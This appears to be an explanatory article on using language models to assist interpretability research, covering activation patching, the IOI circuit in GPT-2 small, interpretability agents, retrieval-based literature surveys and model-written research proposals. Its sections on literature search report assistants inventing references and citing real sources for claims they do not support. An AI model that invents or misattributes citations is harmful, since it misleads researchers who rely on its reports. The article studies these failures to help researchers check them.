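# Using Language Models to Assist Interpretability Research

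## Interpretability research and the tasks given to language models

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Developers design a training process that adjusts a very large set of numbers, and the resulting language model can summarise a contract or add two figures by methods that its developers did not choose and mostly cannot describe. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it (*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

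Interpretability research takes skilled researchers a lot of time. Explaining how one model performs one small task has typically required several researchers, as Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Researchers have therefore begun to use other language models as assistants for parts of the work. The assistant is usually a recent commercial model that reads papers, writes code or runs experiments for the researcher, while the model under study is often small and old.

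### What is inside a transformer

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token position, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. The numbers the model computes between input and output are its activations. They change with the prompt, while the model's weights stay fixed after training. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's best guess.

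Attention heads move information from one position to another. At each position, a head spreads its attention over the current and earlier positions, reads mainly from those that get the most attention, and writes the result into the residual stream. One part of the head's weights determines where it reads, and another part determines what it writes. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.9 is head 9 of layer 9.

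Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers alternate with the attention layers. An MLP layer processes each position separately, passing the numbers there through a wide row of artificial neurons and adding the output back to them.

Researchers most often study two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP layers. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges, and a circuit as the part of the graph responsible for the behaviour.

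Components are convenient units to study, but they are not always meaningful. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and an attention head can too. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the activations and using only a few directions at a time. Researchers call a direction a feature when they think it represents a concept, such as "past tense".

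A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network, with two layers, used to find features. The encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, and training pushes nearly all of them to zero on any given input. The decoder has to rebuild the original activations from the few that remain. Each entry in the list corresponds to one direction, and a researcher names the entry by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

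Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct a model's activations imperfectly. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features, and GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the pretraining compute. The features an SAE learns also depend on its training text. SAEs trained on ordinary web-style data generally lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted data have one.

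Ordinary models have no known set of features to compare against, so nobody can verify that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found real features rather than by-products of reconstruction. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) addresses this by testing the method on a language model with a known reference set of directions. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and found that differences in design and evaluation make it harder to judge how well SAEs work.

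### Reading activations and changing them

In the task that Wang and colleagues call indirect object identification (IOI), a language model completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. John, whose name occurs twice, is the subject. Researchers usually measure performance by subtracting the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary". This logit difference is positive when the model assigns "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

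The logit lens shows what the model would predict if it stopped early. It takes the activations h from an intermediate layer and applies the steps that normally follow the last one:

p = softmax(W_U · LN(h))

Here LN is the final normalisation, W_U is the matrix that turns activations into logits, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. If the probability of "Mary" rises sharply at some layer, a component near that layer has probably added that prediction to the activations. The lens decodes activations without changing them, so it cannot show whether later layers use the information it displays.

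Ablation is an intervention in which a researcher removes a component and checks what the model can no longer do. The crude version sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the output's average value. They instead replaced the output with its mean over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes information that varies between sentences, such as which name to output, but keeps information that stays constant, such as the fact that the output is a name.

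Activation patching is more selective. It needs a second, counterfactual prompt that differs from the clean one in a single respect, for instance "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is now "John". The procedure takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and record the output.
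3. Run the counterfactual prompt again, overwriting one component's activation with the value saved in step 1.

The patching score expresses how far the third run has moved towards the first:

score = (patched − counterfactual) / (clean − counterfactual)

In an invented example, the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −3.0 on the counterfactual and 1.5 after patching. The score is (1.5 + 3.0) / (3.0 + 3.0) = 0.75, so the patch has restored three quarters of the gap. Zhang and Nanda (2023) normalise in the same way in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out. In the example above, a logit difference of 3.6 after patching would give a score of 1.1.

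A component can score high without doing the job. The model starts the third run with a strong preference for "John", and a patch that simply damages the model will weaken that preference. If the damage removed all preference between the two names, the logit difference would be 0 and the score would be 0.5. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise checking the two logits separately. They still prefer the logit difference to other measures, partly because it cancels out anything that raises both names' logits equally.

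What a patch tests also depends on its direction. Putting clean activations into the counterfactual run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting counterfactual activations into the clean run tests whether the behaviour needs the component. If either of two heads can do a job alone, breaking one changes nothing, so only the sufficiency test detects them. If the job requires both heads, breaking either one disrupts the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. The direction also changes what the score means. When the run starts from the clean prompt, a score of 0.75 means that the patch has moved the model a quarter of the way towards the counterfactual.

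Patching also finds only the components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. In the example above, it would miss a head that detects that a name comes next, because both prompts call for a name. The results can depend heavily on the choice of counterfactual. Zhang and Nanda showed this on a factual recall task in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, by comparing two changes to the subject of the sentence: swapping it for a similar one and adding random noise to it. The noise produced a peak in the early-to-middle MLP layers two to five times as high as the swap did. Two careful teams could therefore patch the same model and disagree about which components matter.

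### The published IOI circuit

GPT-2 small is good at the IOI task. Over 100,000 generated sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the model ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy, presumably because it requires the correct name to score higher than every other token, not only the subject. The paper uses IOI because the task has a single-token answer, controlled templates and an existing literature on its circuit, which partly explains why researchers still work on a model from 2019.

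The circuit that Wang and colleagues describe has 26 attention heads in seven classes. In outline it finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains:

- Duplicate token heads are active at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has already appeared. Previous token heads and induction heads produce a similar signal by a longer route.
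- S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) carry the signal to the end of the prompt, where it steers the name movers away from "John".
- Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) make the right answer less likely, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. Wang and colleagues did not expect to find the remaining class, which they called backup name movers. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because these other heads took over the copying.

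They found the circuit by working backwards from the output with path patching, a variant that changes a component's effect only along chosen routes. Ordinary patching would not have been enough, since Zhang and Nanda detected only one of the three name movers when they patched the heads one at a time over 500 prompts and measured the logit difference.

When researchers ablated everything outside the circuit, it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, a measure they call faithfulness. The circuit did worse on completeness, which requires it and the full model to respond alike when both lose the same heads. A search for sets of heads whose removal made the two respond differently found a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers, although the model cannot do the task when every MLP layer after the first is removed.

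The explanation did yield the prediction that repeating both names should cause errors if the model relies on spotting the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John a third time instead.

### The research cycle and the assistant's part in it

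Sharkey and colleagues divide this kind of investigation into decomposing the network, describing its parts and validating the descriptions. In their account, researchers return to an earlier step when validation fails. Day-to-day work is easier to describe as reading, proposing, testing, checking and reporting.

In the reading stage, an assistant can find and summarise earlier work, for example to check whether anyone has already described head 9.9. In the proposing stage, it can list possible roles for a head, suggest a counterfactual prompt that would distinguish them, and help with triage, which means ranking hypotheses by whether they are worth the effort of testing. Testing is mostly programming, and an assistant can write the patching code, run it, fix it when it crashes and describe the results.

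Checking means testing whether the code did what the report claims and whether the result holds for different prompts. An assistant can do some of this, including on another assistant's work. Sharkey and colleagues observe that papers rarely report the failed hypotheses that led to the final description. An assistant that drafts the report from a complete log of the runs could preserve more of that history than most papers do.

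Conventional programs such as ACDC already automate part of interpretability research without a language model. They find circuits by removing connections one after another and testing whether the behaviour persists, then return a list of components without explaining what each one does. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) describe this explanatory step as still largely manual, and they built their assistant for it.

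Assistants also differ in how much they decide. With a single prompt, a researcher pastes in an attention pattern or an error message, reads the answer and chooses what to do next. In a fixed pipeline, a person writes the steps in advance and a language model carries out some of them. Labelling SAE features usually works this way. A program collects the texts on which a feature is most active, a model writes a label, and a person or another model tries to use the label to predict where the feature will be active in other texts. An agent calls tools, reads the results and decides for itself what to run next.

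Haklay and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to build a pipeline and an agent that explain the heads and MLP layers of known circuits. The pipeline gave Claude logit-lens readings, attention patterns and patching results for ten prompts, with counterfactuals drawn at random, and asked for an explanation in one pass. The agent worked in rounds, each time interpreting the latest results, writing down three to five hypotheses and requesting new experiments. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component. It could also write its own prompts. For example, it tried "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" to test whether an IOI head responded only to giving. A pipeline runs that test only if its designer thought of it beforehand. However, a mistake in a pipeline recurs in every run and a person can fix it once, while an agent can make a different mistake each time.

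### Why the field suits agents, and why it is hard for them

In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk at an event run by the research organisation FAR.AI, Tan (2025) called the field a "dream problem" for research agents. Most of its experiments run entirely on a computer, so an agent needs only a model and some computing power. Many of its claims can be tested causally. If an agent claims that attention head 9.9 copies the name, for example, someone can ablate or patch the head and check the effect. Software for these experiments already exists. According to Tan, general-purpose coding agents can find a particular circuit in a particular model when instructed to.

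But Tan also argued that during 2025 the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. He thinks automation will not advance the field unless some of the evaluation is automated too, and his group's answer is a second agent, MechEvalAgent, that examines the first agent's plan, code and findings. This seems at least partly right. An intervention tests a precise claim very well, but somebody still has to check that the agent ran the intervention it described and that the result supports the claim in the report.

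Explanations of components are hard to compare because they are open-ended prose, and Haklay and colleagues note that they can vary a good deal from run to run. "Copies the indirect object" and "moves whichever name the S-inhibition heads have left alone" might both be fair descriptions of head 9.9 at different levels of detail, and no single test can determine which is better.

Published explanations can be wrong or incomplete, which limits their usefulness for comparison. Earlier work had described attention head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, another small language model, as a "previous token" head. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

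One solution is to study models whose workings the researcher knows in advance. Khan and colleagues test their agent on small transformers built to follow known programs for counting, sorting and similar tasks. These models are less realistic, and there is little need to explain them. Few tasks have published circuits in naturally trained models, and researchers chose those tasks because they were simple to define and study. The published circuits are also in the training data of language models. When asked about the IOI circuit, Claude Opus 4.1 listed its heads by layer and number without running any experiments.

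## Surveying the literature with a language model

A language model's memory is a poor guide to interpretability results less famous than the IOI circuit, and most are. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, invented citations around 78–90% of the time in experiments for OpenScholar, a literature assistant described in *Nature*, according to Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026). Newer assistants usually search before they answer and invent fewer sources, but they still cite real sources for claims those sources do not support.

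A survey with an assistant has six steps:

1. State the question narrowly enough that a source could answer it, and write down what will count as evidence. "What do name mover heads do in GPT-2 small, judging by interventions?" is a better question than "How do attention heads work?"
2. Search in several wordings. Then follow the reference lists of the good results, and look up later works that cite them.
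3. Screen the results by title and abstract, and note the reason for each rejection.
4. Extract the claims into a table, one to a row, with the model, method and evidence behind each. Have the assistant copy out the passage it relied on.
5. Verify each row by opening the source and reading that passage in context.
6. Look for later work that refutes or narrows each claim, including corrections by the original authors.

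An assistant can do most of the searching, screening and extraction, but a person should verify at least the claims that the project will depend on.

### How retrieval-augmented synthesis works

A language model working from memory writes a citation the way it writes any other text, one likely token at a time. Because nothing checks the result against a catalogue, the model can cite a paper that doesn't exist, with authors, a title and a year that all fit the topic. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them.

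The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, built OpenScholar in this way with the University of Washington. Ai2's *Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models*, a post from November 2024, describes the stages:

1. Ai2 collected 45 million open-access papers, divided them into passages and computed an embedding for each passage, about 250 million in all. An embedding is a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
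2. A retriever looks for passages whose embeddings are close to that of the question.
3. A reranker scores these candidates for relevance, and only the best go into the prompt.
4. A language model with 8 billion parameters drafts an answer that cites the passages.
5. The model writes comments on its own draft, the system retrieves more papers to fill the gaps, and the model revises.

Ai2 also put this search and feedback procedure around GPT-4o. On a set of 100 computer science questions, GPT-4o's correctness rose by 12% and its citation F1 rose from 0.1 to 39.5 out of 100. Citation F1 combines two quantities, which Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, define for a related benchmark. Citation precision (P) is the share of citations that at least partly support the claims they are attached to. Citation recall (R) is the share of claims that their citations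 fully support. The combined score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If three quarters of a report's citations are sound but those citations fully support only 30% of its claims, F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.30 / 1.05, or about 43 out of 100. So a score of 39.5 still leaves the reader a lot to check, even though it is a huge improvement on 0.1.

Retrieval also does not stop a model from writing from memory. Ai2 gives an example in which OpenScholar cited a paper it had never retrieved. The system can also miss the paper that introduced a method and cite a later one that mentions it.

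### What scholarly indexes miss

OpenScholar's collection holds only open-access papers, which is a serious gap for this field because interpretability researchers publish much of their work as blog posts, forum threads and long articles on company websites. The logit lens, for example, first appeared in a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong. A tool that cannot search LessWrong will at best find a paper that uses the lens. Researchers need to search forums and company websites separately.

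Differences in vocabulary also cause trouble. Activation patching is also called "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention", and someone interested in backup name movers should also search for "self-repair". The same word can also refer to different procedures. Wang, Variengien and colleagues ablated heads in the IOI circuit by replacing each head's output with an average. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes ablation as removing a component or setting it to zero. Two papers could therefore report different effects from ablating the same head only because they used different procedures. The method column of a claim table should record what the researchers did, not just the name of the method.

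Mechanist is a system of agents that proposes and runs interpretability studies, and its developers credit it with several discoveries. They built its literature search with both of these problems in mind. The search relies mainly on a graph of about 13,000 studies of the mechanisms inside AI models. Most are papers from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and the rest are blog posts that academic databases leave out. A language model labelled each document by its object of study, application and method of analysis, and extracted any stated findings and limitations. The graph links each document to its labels, its authors and the works it cites. A program can start from a method and find the studies that applied it to attention heads, even if their titles share no words.

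Three people checked 100 random records and judged over 90% of the content accurate. Coverage is harder to judge, but the blog posts come mainly from two companies, Anthropic and Goodfire, so anyone using the graph for a survey would still need to search the forums.

A second graph covers 43 million papers in 26 disciplines. It lets the agents borrow ideas from subjects such as psychology and neuroscience.

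To find literature for Mechanist's hypothesis agent, the system first chooses one or both graphs to search and rewrites the question in the vocabulary of each field. Wang, Fang and colleagues give the example "Are language and reasoning abilities separable in large language models?" This becomes a query about reasoning circuits and information in the residual stream for the interpretability graph, and a query about the brain's language network and a second network called the multiple-demand system for the other graph. The system also writes an imaginary abstract for each query and searches with its embedding, because a real abstract is likely to resemble another abstract more than it resembles a question.

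Three searches then run, by keyword, by meaning and by title. Starting from the best matches, the system follows citations and shared labels for a limited number of steps, which can turn up studies that none of the searches found. It merges the ranked lists from the searches with a method called reciprocal rank fusion. In its usual form, the method gives each document d the score

score(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of d in the list)

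and the sum runs over every list that contains the document. A paper that comes second in one list and fifth in another scores 1/62 + 1/65, or about 0.032. A paper that comes first in one list and is absent from the others scores 1/61, or about 0.016. The method thus favours documents that several searches agree on. A last ranking also takes account of citation counts and publication dates, among other signals. The weight on citations could push blog posts down the list, because catalogues rarely count citations to them.

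Wang, Fang and colleagues tested the graph by removing it and comparing the hypotheses that Mechanist then produced. They generated 140 hypotheses on each topic, computed an embedding h for each one and measured diversity as the average distance from the mean embedding c:

D = (1/n) Σ ‖hᵢ − c‖

Without the graph, sets of hypotheses of the same size were less diverse, and diversity stopped growing sooner. This is some evidence that the graph widens the range of ideas, though irrelevant papers might also make the hypotheses more diverse. The result doesn't show whether the graph finds relevant studies that an ordinary search would miss. Comparing the retrieved studies with a list compiled by experts would be a more useful test for someone who wants a complete survey.

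### How much the tools find

Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) ran a test of this kind outside interpretability in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*. For 250 computer science preprints from June 2025, they measured what share of each paper's references a search could recover. Keyword searches of scholarly databases never found more than about 15%, even among 100,000 results. When the system also followed the reference lists of the papers it had found, it recovered over 80% within the first 10,000 results. This is a strong argument for following references in step 2.

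Few researchers would read 10,000 abstracts, however. The best version's first 100 results included 22% of the references, and only 8 of the 100 were papers that the authors had cited. The test was also easier than a real survey in one respect, because the system could read the full text of the finished paper, while a researcher starting a project has only a question.

The authors' reference lists were not a perfect standard either. A language model judge rated 51% of the papers on these lists as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86–88% for the best automated lists of the same length. Authors were about two and a half times as likely as the best automated systems to cite work by the authors or their co-authors. But the judge was given only the title and abstract of each cited paper, so it probably underrated legitimate references to software and standard methods. Sahu and colleagues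 also excluded references that were not on arXiv, the main preprint archive for computer science, so their recall figures don't cover blog posts.

### How good the answers are

OpenScholar has the best-known human evaluation. According to the benchmark survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), the evaluation used 108 questions and 16 experts, none of whom rated answers to their own questions. In Ai2's results, experts preferred answers from the 8-billion-parameter version to those written by another expert 51.5% of the time. They preferred answers from the version built on GPT-4o 72.1% of the time. Experts had spent about an hour writing each human answer.

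Length may explain part of this preference. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*, the two versions' answers averaged 1,447 and 706 words, while the human answers averaged 424. The evaluators mostly credited the systems with greater breadth and depth, which are easier to achieve in a longer answer. The researchers did control for length on 50 questions. On automated scoring, the smaller version beat GPT-4o by 6.1% in correctness, but GPT-4o is now an old model and a weak baseline.

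Part of OpenScholar's benchmark has since become ScholarQA-CS2 (Ai2, *Now in Nature*, 2026), which has 100 test questions from real users and uses a language model to grade the answers. Hwang and colleagues compared its grades with the preferences of five experts. The experts agreed with one another about which report was better in only 55% of cases, and the benchmark agreed with them in 51.6%. Hwang and colleagues concluded that preferences of this kind are best for ranking whole systems. A high leaderboard rank is a reason to try a tool, but it does not guarantee that any particular answer is reliable.

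Models with similar overall grades can also differ in ways that matter to a researcher. *ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) tested eight models on 6,211 questions, each about a single paper. Some questions had no answer in the paper, and the benchmark rewarded models for declining to answer them. An LLM judge gave the models nearly the same grades, but their citation accuracy varied substantially. This suggests choosing a tool by its citation accuracy, though Imran and Solanky work for Khoj, which sells AI assistants, so an independent replication would be welcome.

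### References that do not exist

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each cited title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, then tried Google Scholar for any they had not found. Some references had failed to match long before people wrote with language models, because of typing errors and gaps in the catalogues. The researchers therefore used the earlier failure rate as a baseline and attributed only the increase above it to invented references.

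One study estimates that four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. In August, 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a social science archive, were invented. The study's method gives a good estimate for the whole population of references, but it cannot identify which ones are false. Of the invented references in biology preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% were still in the published version after review.

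Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, did identify individual cases. They examined all 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three language technology conferences where interpretability researchers also publish. A program flagged 2,950 papers with references whose titles it could not match, and the researchers then searched for those works by hand. They found at least one invented reference in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, 3.7% of papers had at least one. The true number is probably higher, because the program checked only references that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences.

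A single failed match is weak evidence that a reference was invented. Only about 5% of the papers with one flagged reference contained an invented one, compared with 61% of those with four. Some matches fail because the catalogue is wrong. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, examined 828 suspicious references in papers on computing education and found that in 229 cases the published paper was correct and the publisher's database was wrong. Sakai and colleagues also warn against assuming that a language model produced every false reference, since authors can copy one from a reference manager or another secondary source.

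A program can check fairly easily whether a cited source exists. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten models and agents in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They found that 3–13% of the web addresses the systems cited had probably never existed, since the addresses did not work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. When the researchers gave three models a small tool for checking links, the share of dead links in the models' answers fell below 1%. For GPT-5.1 it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. In an earlier trial, a smaller model used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

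A working link does not prove that the author, title and year are right. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) introduces CiteTracer, a checker that compares each part of a reference with several catalogues. CiteTracer detected 97.1% of 957 invented references that conference organisers had already caught. All 957 were false, so this test does not show how often it flags real references. CiteTracer puts blog posts, forum threads and code repositories in a separate class because they cannot be verified from catalogues. Many interpretability references will fall into this class, and someone will have to check them by opening the page.

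### Real sources that do not support the claim

A reference can pass all of these checks and still not support the claim it is cited for. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports to answer questions from a set of 130. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and over 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the attached claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) cites a separate audit in which citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%.

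When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links remained valid and relevant. They attribute this to the models mixing up facts from different sources when they have too many to combine, which seems plausible but untested. For a survey, it would be sensible to have the assistant extract claims from one paper at a time and combine them afterwards.

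These percentages probably exaggerate the error rate somewhat. The researchers applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the model may not have meant it to cover. An LLM judge made the decisions, and people reviewed only 50–100 of them. The questions were also about general topics, so the rates for interpretability papers could differ. Even so, the gap between relevance and support is large enough to matter.

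To catch this fault, someone has to compare the claim with the passage. They should check the model, the task, the size of the effect and any hedge such as "possibly". If given only the claim and the source text, a second assistant can do a first pass and mark cases where it finds no supporting passage. Neither this comparison nor a check that the source exists will reveal that a later paper has overturned the result, so step 6 needs a separate search.

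### A claim table for name mover heads

Suppose that a researcher asks what name mover heads do and searches for "name mover" and "indirect object identification". The results include *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*. Mamba is a different kind of language model with no attention heads, so the researcher screens that paper out for this question. A first version of the table might look like this:

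| Claim | Source | Model | Method | Evidence | Later challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy the remaining name to the output | Wang, Variengien and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Path patching | The 26-head circuit that includes them keeps 87% of the logit difference | Zhang and Nanda detected only one of the three by patching single heads |
| Backup heads take over if the name movers are missing | Wang, Variengien and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Mean ablation of all three heads | The logit difference falls by only 5% | Not yet searched; try "self-repair" |
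| Name movers avoid the name that occurs twice | Wang, Variengien and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Adding a sentence that repeats the other name | The model prefers the wrong name 23% of the time, against 0.4% in the control | Not yet searched |
| Heads 10.7 and 11.10 oppose the name movers, possibly as a hedge | Wang, Variengien and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Path patching | They make the right answer less likely; the reason is a guess | Not yet searched; try "copy suppression" |
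| Patching single heads reveals only one name mover | Zhang and Nanda | GPT-2 small | Activation patching on 500 prompts | One of the three heads detected | May reflect the method's sensitivity, not the heads' roles |

Four of the five rows come from one paper, and all five concern GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. A reader could easily miss this in a prose summary that cited the paper four times. The table supports an answer about GPT-2 small, but the researcher would need other sources to make a claim about language models in general.

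The first row also shows how an assistant can cite a real paper for a false claim. It might write that name movers account for 87% of the model's performance on the task. The paper does report that number, but for all 26 heads in the circuit. Dropping "possibly" from the fourth row would present a guess as a finding.

The last column needs the most care, because an empty cell can mean that nobody has challenged the claim or that nobody has looked for challenges. The researcher should write "searched, nothing found" only after checking later papers that cite the original and searching the forums, and should include the date and search terms.

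## Proposing research questions and choosing which to test

A claim table also shows what nobody has tried. Every row in the table on name mover heads concerns GPT-2 small, so one obvious project is to look for backup heads in a larger model. An assistant can suggest dozens of projects like this in a minute. It can also suggest causes for an observed behaviour, such as a model misreading a piece of code only when the variables have certain names. The two tasks need different prompts and different standards. An experiment can often show within a day whether a proposed cause is right, but researchers also have to judge whether a project is worth three months of work, and a sound one may not be.

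### Proposing a project

To propose a useful project, the assistant needs information about what people have already found and what the team can do. Researchers should give it the claim table with its empty cells, a list of the models and computing power available, and the results of the team's earlier experiments, including the failures. They should ask for at least ten proposals, each with a question, two or more answers that an informed person might expect, an experiment that would distinguish between those answers, and a result that would refute the idea.

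The team can test whether the larger model has backup heads by removing its main name movers. If the logit difference then falls by as much as those heads had contributed, no other heads took over, so the model doesn't have backup heads. A proposal that no result could rule out is hard to abandon, because its supporters can read almost any outcome as partial confirmation.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers, and the kind of research it did shifted with the one or two sentences that set the research area. It is therefore better to run several differently worded prompts than to ask for a longer list with one prompt. AI reviewers rated the five papers' novelty and generality low, but nobody had calibrated those reviewers against human decisions.

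The best evidence on model-written project ideas comes from a study in which people actually carried them out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and assigned each of them an idea at random. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written the other 24. All of them were for projects in language technology, on topics such as factuality and bias. The researchers did not know who or what had written their idea, and they could change experimental details but not the core method. They spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from. Experts had already scored the same ideas as written proposals in an earlier study, so the researchers could compare the scores before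 and after execution:

| Mean score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After execution, scores for the model's ideas fell by between 1.05 and 1.98 points, while scores for the human ideas fell by at most 0.63. The difference between these drops is statistically significant on all four measures. The human ideas then scored higher on all four, but none of those differences is significant when each idea counts once. The study is therefore good evidence that experts overrated the model's proposals on paper, but weak evidence that the human ideas led to better projects. Si and colleagues also found that scores before and after execution were only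 weakly correlated in most cases, which suggests that reading proposals is an unreliable way to choose projects.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, and later findings are mixed. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that automatically implements a model's ideas and feeds the results back to it. When they used the results to guide an evolutionary search, the ideas tended to stop improving early. Using the results to train the model improved the average idea but not the best ones, because the model settled on simple ideas.

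*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals from six newer models with human research in the same areas. For five of the six, the proposals differed from the human work more than the citations did, so more reading is unlikely to close the gap. Reviewers rated the proposals 11 points below the human papers overall. On execution, they rated proposals that resembled some human work 8 points lower and those that didn't 15 points lower. But the reviewers also flagged 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, which may have affected their ratings. Also, a proposal that matches no human paper is not necessarily bad.

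Models do far better when someone else sets the problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight machine learning tasks, each with a numerical score to raise and 40 hours on one graphics processor. The models and experts only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used the computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Unlike many interpretability questions, these tasks were chosen to be easy to verify and give quick feedback. These studies tentatively suggest that current models choose experiments well once the goal and the score are fixed, but are worse at choosing goals.

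In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda argues that interpretability researchers should ground their projects in objective tasks. His team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For the first half of the year they tried to improve measures such as how well an SAE reconstructs activations, and he thinks they learned little from it. They made more progress when they asked what SAEs could do. SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but simpler methods were better at detecting or manipulating a concept the researcher already had in mind.

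Nanda now starts from a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping a model from believing that it is being tested, and looks for a proxy task on today's models. He still wants researchers to follow their curiosity, but only for about two weeks. They should then find an objective task that shows whether they have learned something true and useful, and otherwise change their approach or drop the project. His reasons are that researchers fool themselves easily and that a true finding can still be useless.

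The task may be a poor proxy for the goal, and a team can then raise its score for months without learning anything that matters. Nanda accepts this risk and asks for tasks that the team has reason to think will track the goal. His case for objective tasks seems even stronger when an assistant proposes the projects, because its proposals are plentiful and read well. An objective task can eliminate the bad ones without relying on anyone's opinion of the writing.

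### Proposing causes for a behaviour

When the job is to explain something a model does, the prompt can be much more specific:

1. Turn the behaviour into a yes-or-no question that can be answered from one output, and measure how often the answer is yes.
2. Give the assistant the full prompt, outputs with and without the behaviour, and the results of anything already tried. Leave out the explanation you favour.
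3. Ask for five to ten competing causes, including dull ones such as an ambiguous prompt or a memorised answer.
4. For each cause, ask for a change to the prompt or the model, the effect it predicts, and what a rival cause predicts for the same change.

The last step matters most, because even a well-run experiment cannot show which of two causes is responsible if both predict the same result.

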